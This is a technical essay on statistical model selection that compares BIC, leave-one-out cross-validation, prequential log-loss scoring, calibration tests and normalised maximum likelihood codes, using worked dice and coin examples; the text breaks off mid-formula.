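Khalil and Leung (2026), in *Model Order Selection for Overparameterized Hidden Markov Models*, measured how often BIC recovers the number of states in simulated data. They generated 1,200 data sets with three states and 2,000 observations each, and 1,200 with eight states and 10,000 observations each. BIC found the right number in 67% of the first group and 49% of the second, where its choices were on average 1.7 states too low. Too large a penalty could produce this underestimate, but so could states that are hard to tell apart. The difficulty of telling states apart probably explains much of the result, since BIC's success rate ranged from 0% in several of the noisiest settings to 100% in the easiest.

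### Six-sided die, balanced counts

Suppose someone rolls a six-sided die n times and each face comes up exactly n/6 times. One model gives each face probability 1/6. The other has five free parameters and a uniform Dirichlet prior over the six probabilities. The flexible model fits these rolls best when all six probabilities are 1/6, so the two models fit equally well in hindsight, and any gap between their prequential scores is entirely regret.

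The table gives the gap in favour of the fair model, in bits, under the prequential score and under leave-one-out cross-validation. The last column is BIC's penalty.

| Rolls | Prequential gap | Leave-one-out gap | (5/2) log₂ n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4.41 | 6.03 | 8.96 |
| 60 | 9.27 | 6.93 | 14.77 |
| 600 | 17.32 | 7.18 | 23.07 |
| 6,000 | 25.60 | 7.21 | 31.38 |

The prequential column comes from the closed form 5! × (n/6)!⁶/(n + 5)!. Each tenfold increase in n adds about (5/2) log₂ 10 ≈ 8.3 bits.

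For the leave-one-out column, removing a roll leaves n/6 − 1 rolls of that face among the remaining n − 1, so the flexible model gives the missing roll a probability of (n/6)/(n + 5). The fair model gives it 1/6. The flexible model's excess loss is therefore log₂(1 + 5/n) per roll, or n log₂(1 + 5/n) in total, which approaches 5 nats, or 7.21 bits, as n grows. The flexible model still forecasts slightly worse than the fair model at 6,000 rolls, but its excess loss per roll falls roughly as 1/n, so the total levels off.

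At 12 rolls the leave-one-out gap is larger than the prequential gap, and the order switches somewhere between 24 and 30 rolls. The flexible model's uniform prior gives every face a forecast of 1/6 at the start, so its first forecasts aren't bad. In leave-one-out, removing a roll always makes its face the rarest in the remaining data, and the flexible model must then forecast that face. The prequential score therefore penalizes complex models more than leave-one-out does only once there are enough data for the logarithmic term to dominate.

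In *Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection*, Gronau and Wagenmakers (2018) worked out the same limit for a coin with exactly as many heads as tails. The fair-coin model's lead over a model with one free parameter approaches 1 nat. When they convert that lead into a weight for the fair coin, as a Bayesian would convert log marginal likelihoods into probabilities, the weight never gets far above 73%, even with infinitely many balanced tosses. They attribute this to both models being trained on all the data but one item, which helps the model with parameters to estimate but not the model without any.

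They also point out that leave-one-out is equivalent, for large n, to the Akaike information criterion (*AIC*), which adds k nats to the best-fit log-loss. So for large n, the penalty is k nats under leave-one-out and about (k/2) ln n nats under the prequential score.

### Real dice don't give balanced counts

Exactly balanced counts favor the fair-die model because they leave the flexible model no imbalance to fit. Rolls of a fair die usually produce some faces more often than others by chance, and the flexible model can fit those differences. For large n, its maximum log-likelihood exceeds the fair-die model's by approximately half a chi-square variable with five degrees of freedom. This gain averages 2.5 nats and varies a lot from one set of rolls to the next.

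Leave-one-out penalizes the flexible model by 5 nats, so it picks that model whenever the chi-square variable exceeds 10, which happens 7.5% of the time. This probability doesn't depend on n and is the same for a million rolls of a fair die as for a thousand. A selection method is *consistent* if its probability of picking the true model approaches 1 as the data grow. Leave-one-out is therefore not consistent here.

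The prequential penalty grows with n, so the chi-square variable has to exceed a larger threshold. By the same approximation, the flexible model wins by chance about 2.5% of the time at 60 rolls and 0.02% of the time at 600.

A single split does much worse. Suppose the flexible model trains on 80% of the rolls and both models forecast the other 20%. Chance errors in the flexible model's estimates add an average of 0.63 nats to its total loss on the test set. But the test rolls also vary by chance, and if they happen to lean the same way as the training rolls, the flexible model can have the lower loss. The standard deviation of this effect is 1.1 nats, nearly twice the average added loss. For large n, the exact probability of a wrong choice is 30%, the probability that a t-distributed variable with five degrees of freedom exceeds √5/4. More rolls don't reduce it, because the flexible model's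 average excess loss per roll shrinks in the same proportion as the test set grows.

Most of that 30% error rate comes from having only one test set. If we average the score over every possible 80/20 split of the same rolls, the error rate falls to 4.7%, below leave-one-out's. The remaining error comes from the sample itself, so re-splitting can't remove it.

These rates also depend on how many superfluous parameters the flexible model has.

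| Extra free parameters | Leave-one-out picks the flexible model | A single 80/20 split picks it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 42% |
| 5 | 7.5% | 30% |
| 99 | almost never | under 1% |

Estimating 99 useless parameters increases the loss enough to distinguish from noise. The inconsistency of held-out scores matters mostly when deciding whether to add one or two parameters.

The same pattern appears outside the dice example. Arlot and Celisse (2009), in *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection*, report Jun Shao's results for choosing the variables in a linear regression. As n grows, leave-one-out ends up including all the variables that matter, but its probability of also including useless ones doesn't go to zero. In Shao's more general result, cross-validation that trains on $n_t$ of n items behaves like a penalty proportional to 1 + n/$n_t$, which is (k/2)(1 + n/$n_t$)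 nats in the units used here. Leave-one-out has $n_t$ close to n, which gives k nats again. To match BIC's penalty at n = 600, one would have to train on about 111 items and test on the other 489, and the training share would have to keep shrinking as n grew. Few people split their data like that, because the forecasts would come from a model trained on a small part of it.

Lei (2025), in *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability*, proves a condition of this kind for regression with squared error. Cross-validation reliably finds the better of two models if the number of test items, multiplied by the worse model's excess error, grows without limit. When both models have a fixed number of parameters and contain the truth, the excess error shrinks like 1/n, so the test set would have to keep growing relative to the training set, which doesn't happen in ordinary k-fold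 cross-validation. If the worse model's excess error shrinks more slowly than 1/n, as it usually does for very flexible curve-fitting methods, five-fold or ten-fold cross-validation is enough.

Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2018) replied to Gronau and Wagenmakers in *Limitations of "Limitations of Bayesian leave-one-out cross-validation for model selection"*. They objected that perfectly balanced data are artificial, and that nobody should pick a model from a leave-one-out difference without looking at its uncertainty. Their main argument is that the choice between the two models matters little here. A model with an unknown bias contains the fair coin, and after enough fair tosses it forecasts nearly 50% heads, so they see little difference between reporting that the fair coin is best and reporting that the flexible model is best with θ close to ½. They think it shouldn't matter which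 of two models people use if both forecast alike, and they usually prefer the larger one.

This answer works well for forecasting, since choosing the flexible die by mistake after 6,000 rolls adds about 0.0006 bits to the expected log-loss on the next roll, but it works less well for finding out whether the die is fair. Vehtari and his co-authors themselves say that cross-validation is a bad way to select a model when the candidates differ little. Attaching a standard error to the difference only partly helps. Sivula and Magnusson (2020), in *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison*, show that when two models make similar forecasts, the error in the leave-one-out difference can have a skewed distribution, and in some cases the skew persists however large the data set becomes.

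### The errors made while learning

A held-out score penalizes overfitting at the training size used, but not the errors the model made, or would have made, at smaller training sizes. If the test set is small, noise can hide the penalty for overfitting.

A slightly loaded die shows how the two scores can disagree. Suppose one face has probability 0.20 and the other five have 0.16 each. A forecaster who knew these probabilities would have an expected log-loss 0.0038 nats per roll lower than one who called the die fair. The flexible model has to learn them, and its learning error after i rolls is about 5/(2i) nats. This falls below 0.0038 nats at about 660 rolls, so from then on the flexible model is, on average, the better forecaster of the next roll. But because its early forecasts were worse, its total prequential loss doesn't drop below the fair model's until about 3,700 rolls. Between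 660 and 3,700 rolls, a large enough held-out test would favour the flexible model while the prequential score still favoured the fair one.

The same thing happens with real text. Van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij (2008), in *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner*, scored first-order and second-order Markov chains on the characters of Oscar Wilde's *The Picture of Dorian Gray*, with uniform priors on the transition probabilities. The first-order chain forecast better for about the first 100,000 characters and built up a lead of some 40,000 bits. The second-order chain forecast better after that, but its total didn't catch up until about character 310,000. Comparing totals at character 200,000 would have favored the first-order chain, although the second-order chain had forecast better for about the previous 100,000 characters.

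This is called the catch-up phenomenon. The two models used to illustrate it are crude, and much better models of English exist, but the pattern requires only a simple model that learns quickly and a richer one that eventually predicts better. Whether those 40,000 bits should count depends on the purpose of the comparison.

### Wentworth's 100-sided die

John Wentworth's blog post *Cross-Validation vs Bayesian Model Comparison* compares the two methods on simulated dice. Wentworth rolled two 100-sided dice up to 10,000 times each. One was fair, and the second gave half of its faces a probability of 1/200 and the rest 3/200. On each set of rolls, Wentworth compared a model that gives every face equal probability with a model that learns the 100 frequencies from the data. Wentworth made this comparison once by leave-one-out cross-validation, with maximum-likelihood estimates as the forecasts,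 and once by marginal likelihood, with a uniform prior on the frequencies.

Both methods favoured the right model on both dice. They differed on the fair die, where the marginal likelihood increasingly penalised the learning model as rolls accumulated, while the cross-validation line stayed nearly flat.

This was a single run, but its result is what we should expect from the arithmetic above. On the fair die, with 99 free parameters, the marginal likelihood should count against the learning model by about 270 bits at 10,000 rolls, after allowing for the learning model's chance fit to the data. For large samples, the cross-validation difference should settle around k/2 nats, or 71 bits, against the learning model, rather than hover around zero as Wentworth says. But 71 bits looks like almost nothing on a plot that also has to show the loaded die, where the difference reaches well over a thousand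 bits. The spread around the 71-bit average is only about 10 bits, so cross-validation has almost no chance of picking the wrong model here, unlike in the six-sided case.

If a face has come up exactly once, leaving out that roll gives the face an estimated probability of zero and the roll an infinite loss. With 100 faces, this almost certainly happens in the first few hundred rolls, so the cross-validation comparison is meaningful only with more rolls than that.

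According to Wentworth, the two methods measure different things. Cross-validation estimates how well a model will forecast future data of the same kind, so it doesn't matter whether the model was right from the start or took thousands of rolls to get there. The marginal likelihood measures how well the model forecast the data that came in, and thus how probable the model is given the data. Wentworth gives a physical example of why someone might want the second measure. After enough rolls of a fair die, the fair-die model and the learning model make nearly the same forecast for the next roll, but only the fair-die model implies that the die is symmetric, which anyone can check with calipers.

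### Every training size at once

For Bayesian models there is an exact relation between the two kinds of score. *Leave-p-out* cross-validation holds out p of the n items, trains on the other n − p, and averages the log-loss per held-out item over every possible choice of the p items. Write $CV_p$ for that average. Fong and Holmes (2020), in *On the marginal likelihood and crossvalidation*, prove that

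$$-\log m(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\sum_{p=1}^{n}CV_p .$$

The log marginal likelihood is the sum of the leave-p-out scores for every p from 1 to n. This requires that the forecasts be posterior predictives and that the model assign the items the same probability in any order. The coin and die models meet the second condition, but a Markov chain does not.

Three tosses, HHT, are enough to check it. With a uniform prior the marginal likelihood is 1/12, which is 3.585 bits.

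| Tosses held out | What the model forecasts | Average log-loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T from HH (1/4); H from HT (1/2), twice | 1.333 |
| 2 | H and T from H (2/3 and 1/3), twice; H and H from T (1/3 each) | 1.252 |
| 3 | every toss from no data (1/2) | 1.000 |
| Sum | | 3.585 |

Averaging the loop over all n! orderings of the items leaves the total unchanged. Across these orderings, the first i − 1 items run through every training set of that size, and the ith item runs through all the items left over. The average loss at position i is therefore the leave-p-out score with p = n − i + 1. Summing over the positions proves the theorem.

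This puts the growing and flat columns of the die table in one formula. A leave-one-out total is n times $CV_1$, so it counts the average loss at the largest training size n times. The marginal likelihood counts the average loss once at each size from n − 1 down to zero. A superfluous parameter adds about 1/(2i) nats to the loss per forecast after i items. These additions sum to (1/2) ln n over all sizes, whereas n times the last one is a constant.

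The theorem also shows how much of the marginal likelihood comes from forecasts made with very little data. Fong and Holmes point out that a tenth of the terms in the sum use, on average, less than 5% of the data for training, and that the last term uses none, so it scores only the prior. They consider this a weakness and suggest leaving out the terms with the smallest training sets. In their regression example, a very vague prior made the full marginal likelihood favor too simple a model, while the shortened sum favored the right one.

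## What Dawid's principle lets a comparison depend on

Dawid's *weak prequential principle* limits what the assessment of a forecasting system can depend on. In the lecture slides, he writes that it "should depend only on the forecasts it in fact delivered for that sequence", meaning the sequence that occurred. The assessment should ignore the theory behind the forecasts and what the system would have forecast after other outcomes. Leave-one-out cross-validation, for example, forecasts the first item of a sequence from all the later ones. A forecaster who met the data in order would never have issued that forecast, so under Dawid's principle it should have no bearing on how well the forecaster did.

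### Two coins that issue the same forecasts

For the earlier ten tosses HHTHHTHHTH, the coin model with a uniform prior, called the learning coin here, gives ten forecast probabilities of heads, beginning 1/2, 2/3, 3/4. In a second model, the scripted coin, the tosses are independent and the probability of heads on each toss is the corresponding number from those ten.

The two models issue identical forecasts on this sequence but differ on others. After two tails, for example, the learning coin gives heads a probability of 1/4 on the third toss, while the scripted coin still gives 3/4. Nobody would write down the scripted coin's list of forecasts before seeing the tosses, but it makes a convenient check. Any assessment that rates the two coins differently on this sequence must use something besides the issued forecasts and the outcomes.

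| Assessment | Learning coin | Scripted coin |
|---|---|---|
| Prequential score (bits) | 10.37 | 10.37 |
| Leave-one-out (bits) | 10.19 | 10.37 |
| BIC (bits) | 10.47 | 10.37 |
| Probability of seven or more heads | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| Heads expected before any toss (7 came up) | 5 | 6.53 |

The prequential score obeys the principle. Leave-one-out does not, because only one of the learning coin's ten leave-one-out forecasts, the one for the last toss, is a forecast it issued. The other nine are what it would have forecast if the tosses had come in a different order. BIC breaks the principle because it needs the number of free parameters and the best fit in hindsight, and a list of forecasts contains neither. The log marginal likelihood, which BIC approximates, does obey it.

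The last two rows illustrate the violations that Dawid and Vovk (1999), in *Prequential probability*, use to explain the principle. One is the significance level, or p-value, which is the probability a model gives to a result at least as extreme as the observed one. It includes the probabilities of sequences that never happened, and the two coins differ on those sequences. The other violation compares the outcomes with *marginal* probabilities, the ones a model gives to each toss before seeing any. The learning coin's marginal probability of heads is 1/2 on every toss, so it seems to have missed by two heads, while a model that issued the same forecasts seems to have missed by only half a head. Dawid and Vovk add that this test can reject a forecaster who is right. If the learning coin's model is true, the frequency of heads converges to the coin's actual bias, which is hardly ever 1/2.

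Freezing a model and scoring it on later data obeys Dawid's principle, because the frozen model is a new forecasting system whose score depends only on its forecasts and the outcomes. If we freeze the learning coin after five tosses, it assigns heads a probability of 5/7 on each of the other five and scores 5.07 bits on them. The version that keeps learning makes different forecasts and scores 5.46 bits.

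Obeying the principle is little evidence that a method is good. Dawid and Vovk point out that a test that passes every forecaster also obeys it. In the interview with Vovk and Shafer, Dawid calls the principle rather vague, "a meta-principle more than a principle", and doubts that it has had much effect on statistical practice.

### Chance calculations that survive

To find out whether a correct forecaster could easily get a result as bad as the observed one, we need a full probability distribution, including probabilities for sequences that didn't occur. Dawid and Vovk's *strong prequential principle* permits this calculation on one condition. When the outcomes follow the forecaster's own distribution, the chance properties of the assessment must be the same whatever that distribution is, at least approximately for long sequences.

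Their counterexample has two models for a series of measurements. Both forecast the first measurement with a normal distribution of mean 0 and variance 4/3. After that, one model forecasts each measurement with a mean of half the previous one and a variance of 1, while the other always uses a mean of 2 and a variance of 1. If every measurement turns out to be 4, the two models make the same forecasts throughout. But suppose each model is tested by the probability it gives, before any measurements are seen, that the last one will be 4 or more. This p-value is 0.00027 for the model that follows the previous value and 0.023 for the other, about 85 times as much. If the test used the sum of the measurements instead, the two p-values would agree as the series grows longer, because for both models the sum would then measure how far the outcomes exceeded the forecasts.

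Calibration tests also satisfy the strong principle. For yes-or-no outcomes, let $p_i$ be the forecast probability and $x_i$ the outcome, 1 or 0. A forecaster is calibrated overall if the average of $x_i-p_i$ goes to zero. Every distribution gives this event probability 1 when the forecasts come from that same distribution, with no need for independence. For a finite sequence one can use

$$Z=\frac{\sum_i (x_i-p_i)}{\sqrt{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}} ,$$

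which is approximately standard normal if data collection continues until the sum under the root passes some large number fixed in advance. On the ten tosses, Z is 0.32 for both coins, which is unremarkable, though ten tosses are too few for the approximation to be good.

Checking calibration doesn't require knowing how the forecaster works. A chart in *Verification of internal risk measure estimates* (2014) shows 2,820 twelve-hour forecasts that a Chicago weather forecaster made between 1972 and 1976, and the forecast probabilities match the observed frequencies well.

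Overall calibration is a weak test. Dawid (2004), in *Probability, Causality and the Empirical World*, gives the example of a forecaster who always says 50% and passes the test when the outcomes alternate 0, 1, 0, 1. A stronger test also requires calibration on every subsequence picked by a computable rule that uses only earlier outcomes. The constant forecaster fails this test on the items that follow a 1, because those outcomes are always 0. Log-loss can reveal the same weakness without a selection rule, but only by comparison with another model. The constant forecaster loses 1 bit on every item, while a first-order Markov chain soon loses almost nothing.

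### One number per item

The principle allows an assessment to use the whole of each issued forecast. Log-loss uses only the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. Suppose two forecasters both give rain 60%. One splits the other 40% evenly between snow and dry weather, and the other puts all of it on snow. If it rains, both lose 0.74 bits. A squared-error score, summed over the three possibilities, would be 0.24 for the forecaster who split the remainder and 0.32 for the other. Both scores obey the weak principle, but to compute log-loss we need to record only one number per item from each forecaster. (With two possible outcomes that one number determines the whole forecast, so the distinction disappears.)

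The score needs only the probability given to each observed outcome, so it doesn't matter whether a model produced that probability. Dawid's list of forecasting systems includes "no system", with day-by-day weather forecasts as the example. The score can therefore compare a human forecaster with a statistical model. The other procedures in the table have no obvious way to make this comparison. BIC requires a parameter count, which a person doesn't have. Leave-one-out would require the forecaster to forget one day's weather and forecast it again knowing the weather on later days. A p-value for the season's total rainfall would require the forecaster's probabilities for every possible season.

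The comparison reflects each side's information as well as its skill. If the human has radar data that the equation doesn't use, the score can't separate the effect of that data from the effect of skill. Dawid's 2004 paper makes a related point about calibration: whether a forecast counts as valid depends on the information available when it was made.

Two forecasters can be compared even if neither is right. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2019) gives an example in which a fair coin decides whether it rains, one forecaster always says 60% and the other always says 10%. Their expected log-losses are 1.03 and 1.74 bits per day, so after a month the first forecaster should lead by about 21 bits. For models that give a probability to the whole sequence, the difference in prequential scores is the log of their likelihood ratio. Dawid notes in the slides that likelihood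 can therefore be used without assuming that any of the models is true.

### The likelihood principle

The *likelihood principle* also rules out arguments based on data that nobody observed. It holds that all the evidence an observation provides about a model's parameters is in the likelihoods of the parameter values. *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction* (2023) lists dependence on the observed data alone as the feature the two principles share.

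A p-value can depend on the rule for when to stop collecting data, but the prequential score does not. Suppose someone tosses a coin nine times and gets HHTHHTHHT. If the plan was to toss nine times, the p-value for a fair coin is the probability of six or more heads, which is 0.25. If the plan was to stop at the third tail, it is the probability of needing nine or more tosses, which is 0.14. The fair coin's prequential score is 9 bits under either plan.

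The principles are not equivalent, however, because the likelihood principle presupposes a statistical model with parameters, while the weak prequential principle applies to any list of forecasts. The prequential principle also allows more ways of using the list. Suppose two heads come up, and one forecaster gave heads 1/2 both times while another gave 1/4 and then 1. Both gave the sequence a probability of 1/4, so their likelihoods are equal, but a calibration test can distinguish them because the first expected 1 head and the second 1.25. The prequential score satisfies both principles. *Fisherian Inference in Likelihood and Prequential Frames of Reference* (Dawid, 1991) treats each principle as a guide to choosing the model for an analysis, which need not be the model of how the data arose.

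### Estimates that never converge

The slides give an example where the forecasts are fine even though the parameter estimates don't approach the true values as data accumulate. Statisticians usually check for that convergence when they assess an estimation method. In the example, every item is normal with mean μ and variance σ², and every pair of items has the same positive correlation ρ. We can picture this as a single random shock, drawn once and added to every item, plus independent noise.

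One sequence contains one draw of the shock, so the estimates of μ, σ² and ρ don't converge to the true values as the sequence grows. The average of the items settles at μ plus the shock, which has a standard deviation of σ√ρ. The sample variance settles at (1 − ρ)σ², since the shock doesn't vary within the sequence. The maximum-likelihood estimate of ρ is 0.

Now compare the forecasts. After n items with average $\bar x$, the true distribution forecasts the next item with

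$$\text{mean}=\bar x+\frac{(1-\rho)(\mu-\bar x)}{n\rho+1-\rho},\qquad \text{variance}=(1-\rho)\sigma^2+\frac{\rho(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{n\rho+1-\rho}.$$

The second term in each shrinks to zero, leaving the sample average and (1 − ρ)σ², the values the wrong estimates converge to. Suppose μ = 0, σ = 1 and ρ = 0.5, and the first 100 items have an average of 0.7 and a variance of 0.5. The true distribution forecasts item 101 with mean 0.693 and variance 0.505, while someone who plugs in the estimates uses 0.7 and 0.5. From here on, the prequential score will hardly distinguish the two forecasters, even though one uses the right parameters and the other treats the items as independent.

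### When the unseen forecasts matter

The same example shows a drawback of the principle. Suppose a second sequence begins with a new shock, so that the true distribution forecasts its first item with mean 0 and variance 1. The fitted model still uses mean 0.7 and variance 0.5, and its expected log-loss on that item is 0.93 bits higher. Almost nothing in the first sequence indicated this.

Shmaya (2008), in *Many inspections are manipulable*, proves a theorem that also counts against relying on issued forecasts alone. It covers pass-or-fail tests that use only one-step forecasts and outcomes and are Borel functions, a class broad enough to include any rule an inspector is likely to write down. If such a test passes a true expert with high probability, someone who knows nothing can pass it with nearly the same probability, whatever the outcomes, by choosing forecasts at random in a suitable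 way. Calibration tests are a special case. Some tests that require a complete distribution before any data arrive do not have this weakness, so the forecasts the principle discards can help to detect a forecaster who knows nothing.

The best reply is that comparing two forecasters is a different task from certifying one. Al-Najjar and Weinstein show in *Comparative Testing of Experts* that a simple test can identify which of two forecasters is informed, without using forecasts for unrealized outcomes. As Kavaler and Smorodinsky describe it, either the test finds the informed forecaster or the uninformed one's forecasts were close to the informed one's.

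Kavaler and Smorodinsky then set three conditions for a comparison. It must ignore the forecasters' names. Neither forecaster, judging by their own probabilities, should expect it to come out strongly for the other. And a forecaster who gave some event a sufficiently higher probability than the rival did should have a chance of being preferred if that event happens. Essentially one test meets all three conditions. It ranks each forecaster by the probability they gave to the realized sequence, divided by the sum of both forecasters' probabilities for it. This ratio depends only on the difference in prequential scores. The theorem only considers tests that use issued forecasts and outcomes, so it can't show that forecasts that were never issued are worthless. But it gives a strong reason to use log-loss to anyone who accepts the weak principle.

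Dawid replies in the 2004 paper with what he calls Jeffreys's law, which says that we don't need to distinguish between theories if no data could ever distinguish them. If two computable forecasting systems are both calibrated on every computable subsequence of the same data, their forecasts for that sequence converge. Dawid concedes in a footnote that this implies nothing about their forecasts for other sequences.

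In practice, the way to handle the two-sequence problem is to score data that contain the situations of interest. With fifty short sequences instead of one long one, the score includes the first item of each, and a model that ignores the shocks incurs the extra loss fifty times. Without such data, the score provides no evidence about how the models would perform in those situations. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) develops statistical tests for differences in past forecasting performance and leaves users to rely on their own beliefs when extrapolating to the future.

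## Choosing how each model makes its forecasts

A model with free parameters can have several prequential scores, because the score depends on the rule that turns the model into a forecasting system. Most of the scores so far came from the Bayesian rule, which forecasts with the posterior predictive. The main alternatives are plug-in forecasts, which usually need less computation, and normalised maximum likelihood, a code from Rissanen's minimum description length (MDL) school.

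### Bayesian averages and plug-in estimates

As a formula, the posterior predictive is

$$p(x_{i+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_i)=\int p_\theta(x_{i+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_i)\,w(\theta\mid x_1,\dots,x_i)\,d\theta .$$

The Bayesian forecast doesn't require knowing in advance how many items will arrive. The difficulty is computing the integral over the model's parameters, which is easy for counts with a Dirichlet prior but needs numerical approximation for most other models.

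A plug-in forecast replaces the integral with a single estimate:

$$p(x_{i+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_i)=p_{\hat\theta_i}(x_{i+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_i),$$

where $\hat\theta_i$ uses only the first i items. It doesn't need the sample size either. The user must re-estimate after every item, which takes one addition and one division if the estimate is an average. The low cost explains the popularity of plug-ins, including for neural networks.

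The obvious estimate is the best-fitting (maximum-likelihood) value, which for a coin is the raw frequency of heads. As shown earlier, its loss on HHTHHTHHTH is infinite unless the forecaster smooths it with imaginary data. Grünwald and de Rooij (2005), in *Asymptotic Log-loss of Prequential Maximum Likelihood Codes*, add a fake first outcome $x_0$ that counts as $n_0$ observations:

$$\hat\mu_i=\frac{n_0x_0+x_1+\dots+x_i}{n_0+i}.$$

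For a coin, with heads written as 1 and tails as 0, setting $x_0=1/2$ and $n_0=2$ gives Laplace's rule. Keeping $x_0=1/2$ but setting $n_0=1$ adds half a head and half a tail to the counts. Both rules also give Bayesian forecasts. The second uses *Jeffreys' prior*, whose density is proportional to the square root of the Fisher information. For a coin, this prior puts extra weight on biases near 0 and 1. Grünwald and Roos note that plug-in and Bayesian forecasts match exactly in this way only for coins and other categorical data.

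The other repair, which Grünwald and de Rooij credit to Dawid, is to forecast 1/2 until both heads and tails have appeared and then switch to raw frequencies.

### Normalised maximum likelihood

The MDL school wanted a code that doesn't depend on a prior. Its preferred one, *normalised maximum likelihood* (NML), starts from the best fit in hindsight, which is too good to be a forecast because the best-fit probabilities of all possible sequences add up to more than 1. Dividing by their sum fixes that:

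$$p_{\text{NML}}(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\frac{\max_\theta p_\theta(x_1,\dots,x_n)}{\sum_{y}\max_\theta p_\theta(y_1,\dots,y_n)} .$$

The sum runs over every possible data set of length n. For ten coin tosses there are 1,024 sequences, but those with equally many heads have the same best fit, so eleven terms are enough:

$$\sum_{h=0}^{10}\binom{10}{h}\left(\frac{h}{10}\right)^{h}\left(\frac{10-h}{10}\right)^{10-h}=4.66 .$$

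The NML score on every sequence is therefore the best-fit log-loss plus log₂ 4.66 = 2.22 bits. No other system can guarantee a smaller regret, because a system with a regret below 2.22 bits on all 1,024 sequences would give each of them more probability than NML does, and its probabilities would add up to more than 1.

NML needs the sample size n in advance, because its normalizing sum depends on n. By Grünwald and Roos's calculation, the probability that a sequence of coin tosses starts with two heads is 0.4 if two tosses are planned and 0.397 if three are planned. With ten tosses it is 0.390. The first toss has probability 0.5 of being heads at any planned length. After one head, the forecast of a second is therefore 0.80 with two planned tosses, 0.795 with three and 0.78 with ten, although the forecaster has seen the same single toss in each case.

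A sequential version avoids this by treating every item as if it were the last. It gives each possible next item a probability proportional to the best-fit likelihood of the data with that item included. However, Grünwald and Roos report a proof that no rule independent of n can match NML's worst case for categorical data, even in the limit.

The table gives the scores of all these rules, in bits, on the usual ten tosses, on the same tosses with the heads first, and on ten straight heads. (The raw-frequency rule has no data for its first forecast, so it starts at 1/2.)

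| Forecasting rule | HHTHHTHHTH | HHHHHHHTTT | HHHHHHHHHH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw frequencies | infinite | infinite | 1.00 |
| 1/2 until both sides appear, then raw frequencies | 9.98 | 13.17 | 10.00 |
| Laplace's rule | 10.37 | 10.37 | 3.46 |
| Half a pseudo-count per side | 10.84 | 10.84 | 2.50 |
| NML for ten tosses | 11.03 | 11.03 | 2.22 |
| Sequential NML | 11.12 | 10.98 | 2.14 |

The fair coin scores 10 bits on all three sequences. Only the waiting rule beats it on the usual sequence, by 0.02 bits, because it forecasts like a fair coin for the first three tosses. The waiting rule does badly on ten straight heads because it never switches away from those forecasts. NML does worse than Laplace's rule on the usual sequence because it assigns more probability to lopsided sequences.

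For many common models the NML sum is infinite. For a single Poisson count x, for example, the best-fitting mean gives probability $e^{-x}x^x/x!$, or roughly $1/\sqrt{2\pi x}$, and these terms add up without limit over all whole numbers x from 0 upwards. One remedy is to cap the Poisson mean. De Rooij and Grünwald, in *An Empirical Study of MDL Model Selection with Infinite Parametric Complexity*, tried caps of 10, 100 and 1,000 when choosing between two models for counts, and the results ranged from good to very bad depending on the cap. Grünwald and Roos prefer to multiply the likelihood by a weight on θ before maximising, which they call a luckiness function. The weight plays much of the role of a prior, though it need not integrate to 1.

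The sum is finite for categorical data, and Grünwald and Roos cite an algorithm that computes it in linear time for any number of categories. This has made NML practical for Bayesian networks, where it can replace the Dirichlet formula for each combination of parent values.

The oldest MDL code, the two-part code, picks the parameter value after seeing all the data, so it isn't a forecasting rule. Suppose a coin's bias is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. Naming one of the three takes log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits, and the ten tosses take another 9.22 bits under 0.8, for a total of 10.80. The Bayesian average over the same three values takes 10.14 bits. The two-part code is always at least as long, because it counts only one of the parameter values that could have produced the data.

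### If the model is right

Dawid calls a forecasting system P *prequentially efficient* for a model if, for any other system Q, P's score minus Q's stays bounded above as the data grow, with probability 1 when the data come from the model. This must hold for almost every parameter value, rather than every value, because a forecaster who always announces 1/2 will beat any learner by an unbounded amount if the coin is exactly fair. Two efficient systems are equally good in the long run, in the sense that the difference between their scores stays bounded.

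The scores of two efficient systems can differ only by a bounded amount. A Bayesian system is efficient if its prior density is positive everywhere. A plug-in system is efficient if its estimator is Fisher efficient, meaning its variance is as small as possible in large samples. Skouras and Dawid, in *On efficient probability forecasting systems*, study the plug-in case in more detail and discuss its use for checking and selecting models.

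Adding half a pseudo-count per side scores 0.47 bits worse than Laplace's rule on the ten tosses. If the coin kept landing heads 70% of the time, the gap would approach 0.53 bits. Log-loss differences between models usually grow with the data, so the choice between efficient rules will not affect the result in a large enough sample. It can still matter in a small sample, since the 0.47-bit gap here is larger than the 0.37 bits between Laplace's rule and the fair coin.

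This is reassuring only if the data come from the model. People compare models because they don't know which one is right, and if the candidates don't overlap, at least one of them must be wrong.

### If the model is wrong

Grünwald and de Rooij worked out what happens to the plug-in in that case. Their theorem covers one-parameter exponential families, which include the Poisson, the geometric, and the normal with either its mean or its variance fixed. In such a family the maximum-likelihood estimate depends on the data only through the average of some quantity X, which for counts is the count itself. The items must be independent draws from one distribution, which need not belong to the model. For the standard families it is enough that this distribution has a finite fourth moment. The plug-in's expected regret is then

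$$\frac{c}{2}\ln n+\text{constant},\qquad c=\frac{\text{variance of }X\text{ in the data's distribution}}{\text{variance of }X\text{ in the closest member of the model}} .$$

The closest member is the one with the lowest expected log-loss, and in these families it has the same mean of X as the data's distribution. (The theorem measures regret against this member instead of the best fit in hindsight. Grünwald and de Rooij prove that the difference tends to a constant if the number of possible outcomes is finite, and conjecture the same more generally.)

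The proof extends the earlier argument for a coin. The average of i items has an expected squared error of (true variance)/i as an estimate of the true mean. An error in the mean adds about (squared error)/(2 × model variance) nats to the expected log-loss of the next forecast. The added loss is therefore about c/(2i) on average, where c is the ratio of the true variance to the model variance. If the model is right, c = 1 and the added loss is about 1/(2i).

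Bayesian forecasts escape this because they are wider than any single member of the model. Consider a model in which every item is normal with unknown mean and variance σ², while the data actually have variance cσ². After i items with average $\bar x$, the plug-in forecast is normal with mean $\bar x$ and variance σ². The Bayesian forecast, with a flat prior, has the same mean but variance σ²(1 + 1/i). The expected squared error of either forecast is cσ²(1 + 1/i). Dividing by the wider variance cancels the factor of 1 + 1/i, so the Bayesian forecast's expected excess loss is

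$$\frac12\ln\left(1+\frac1i\right),$$

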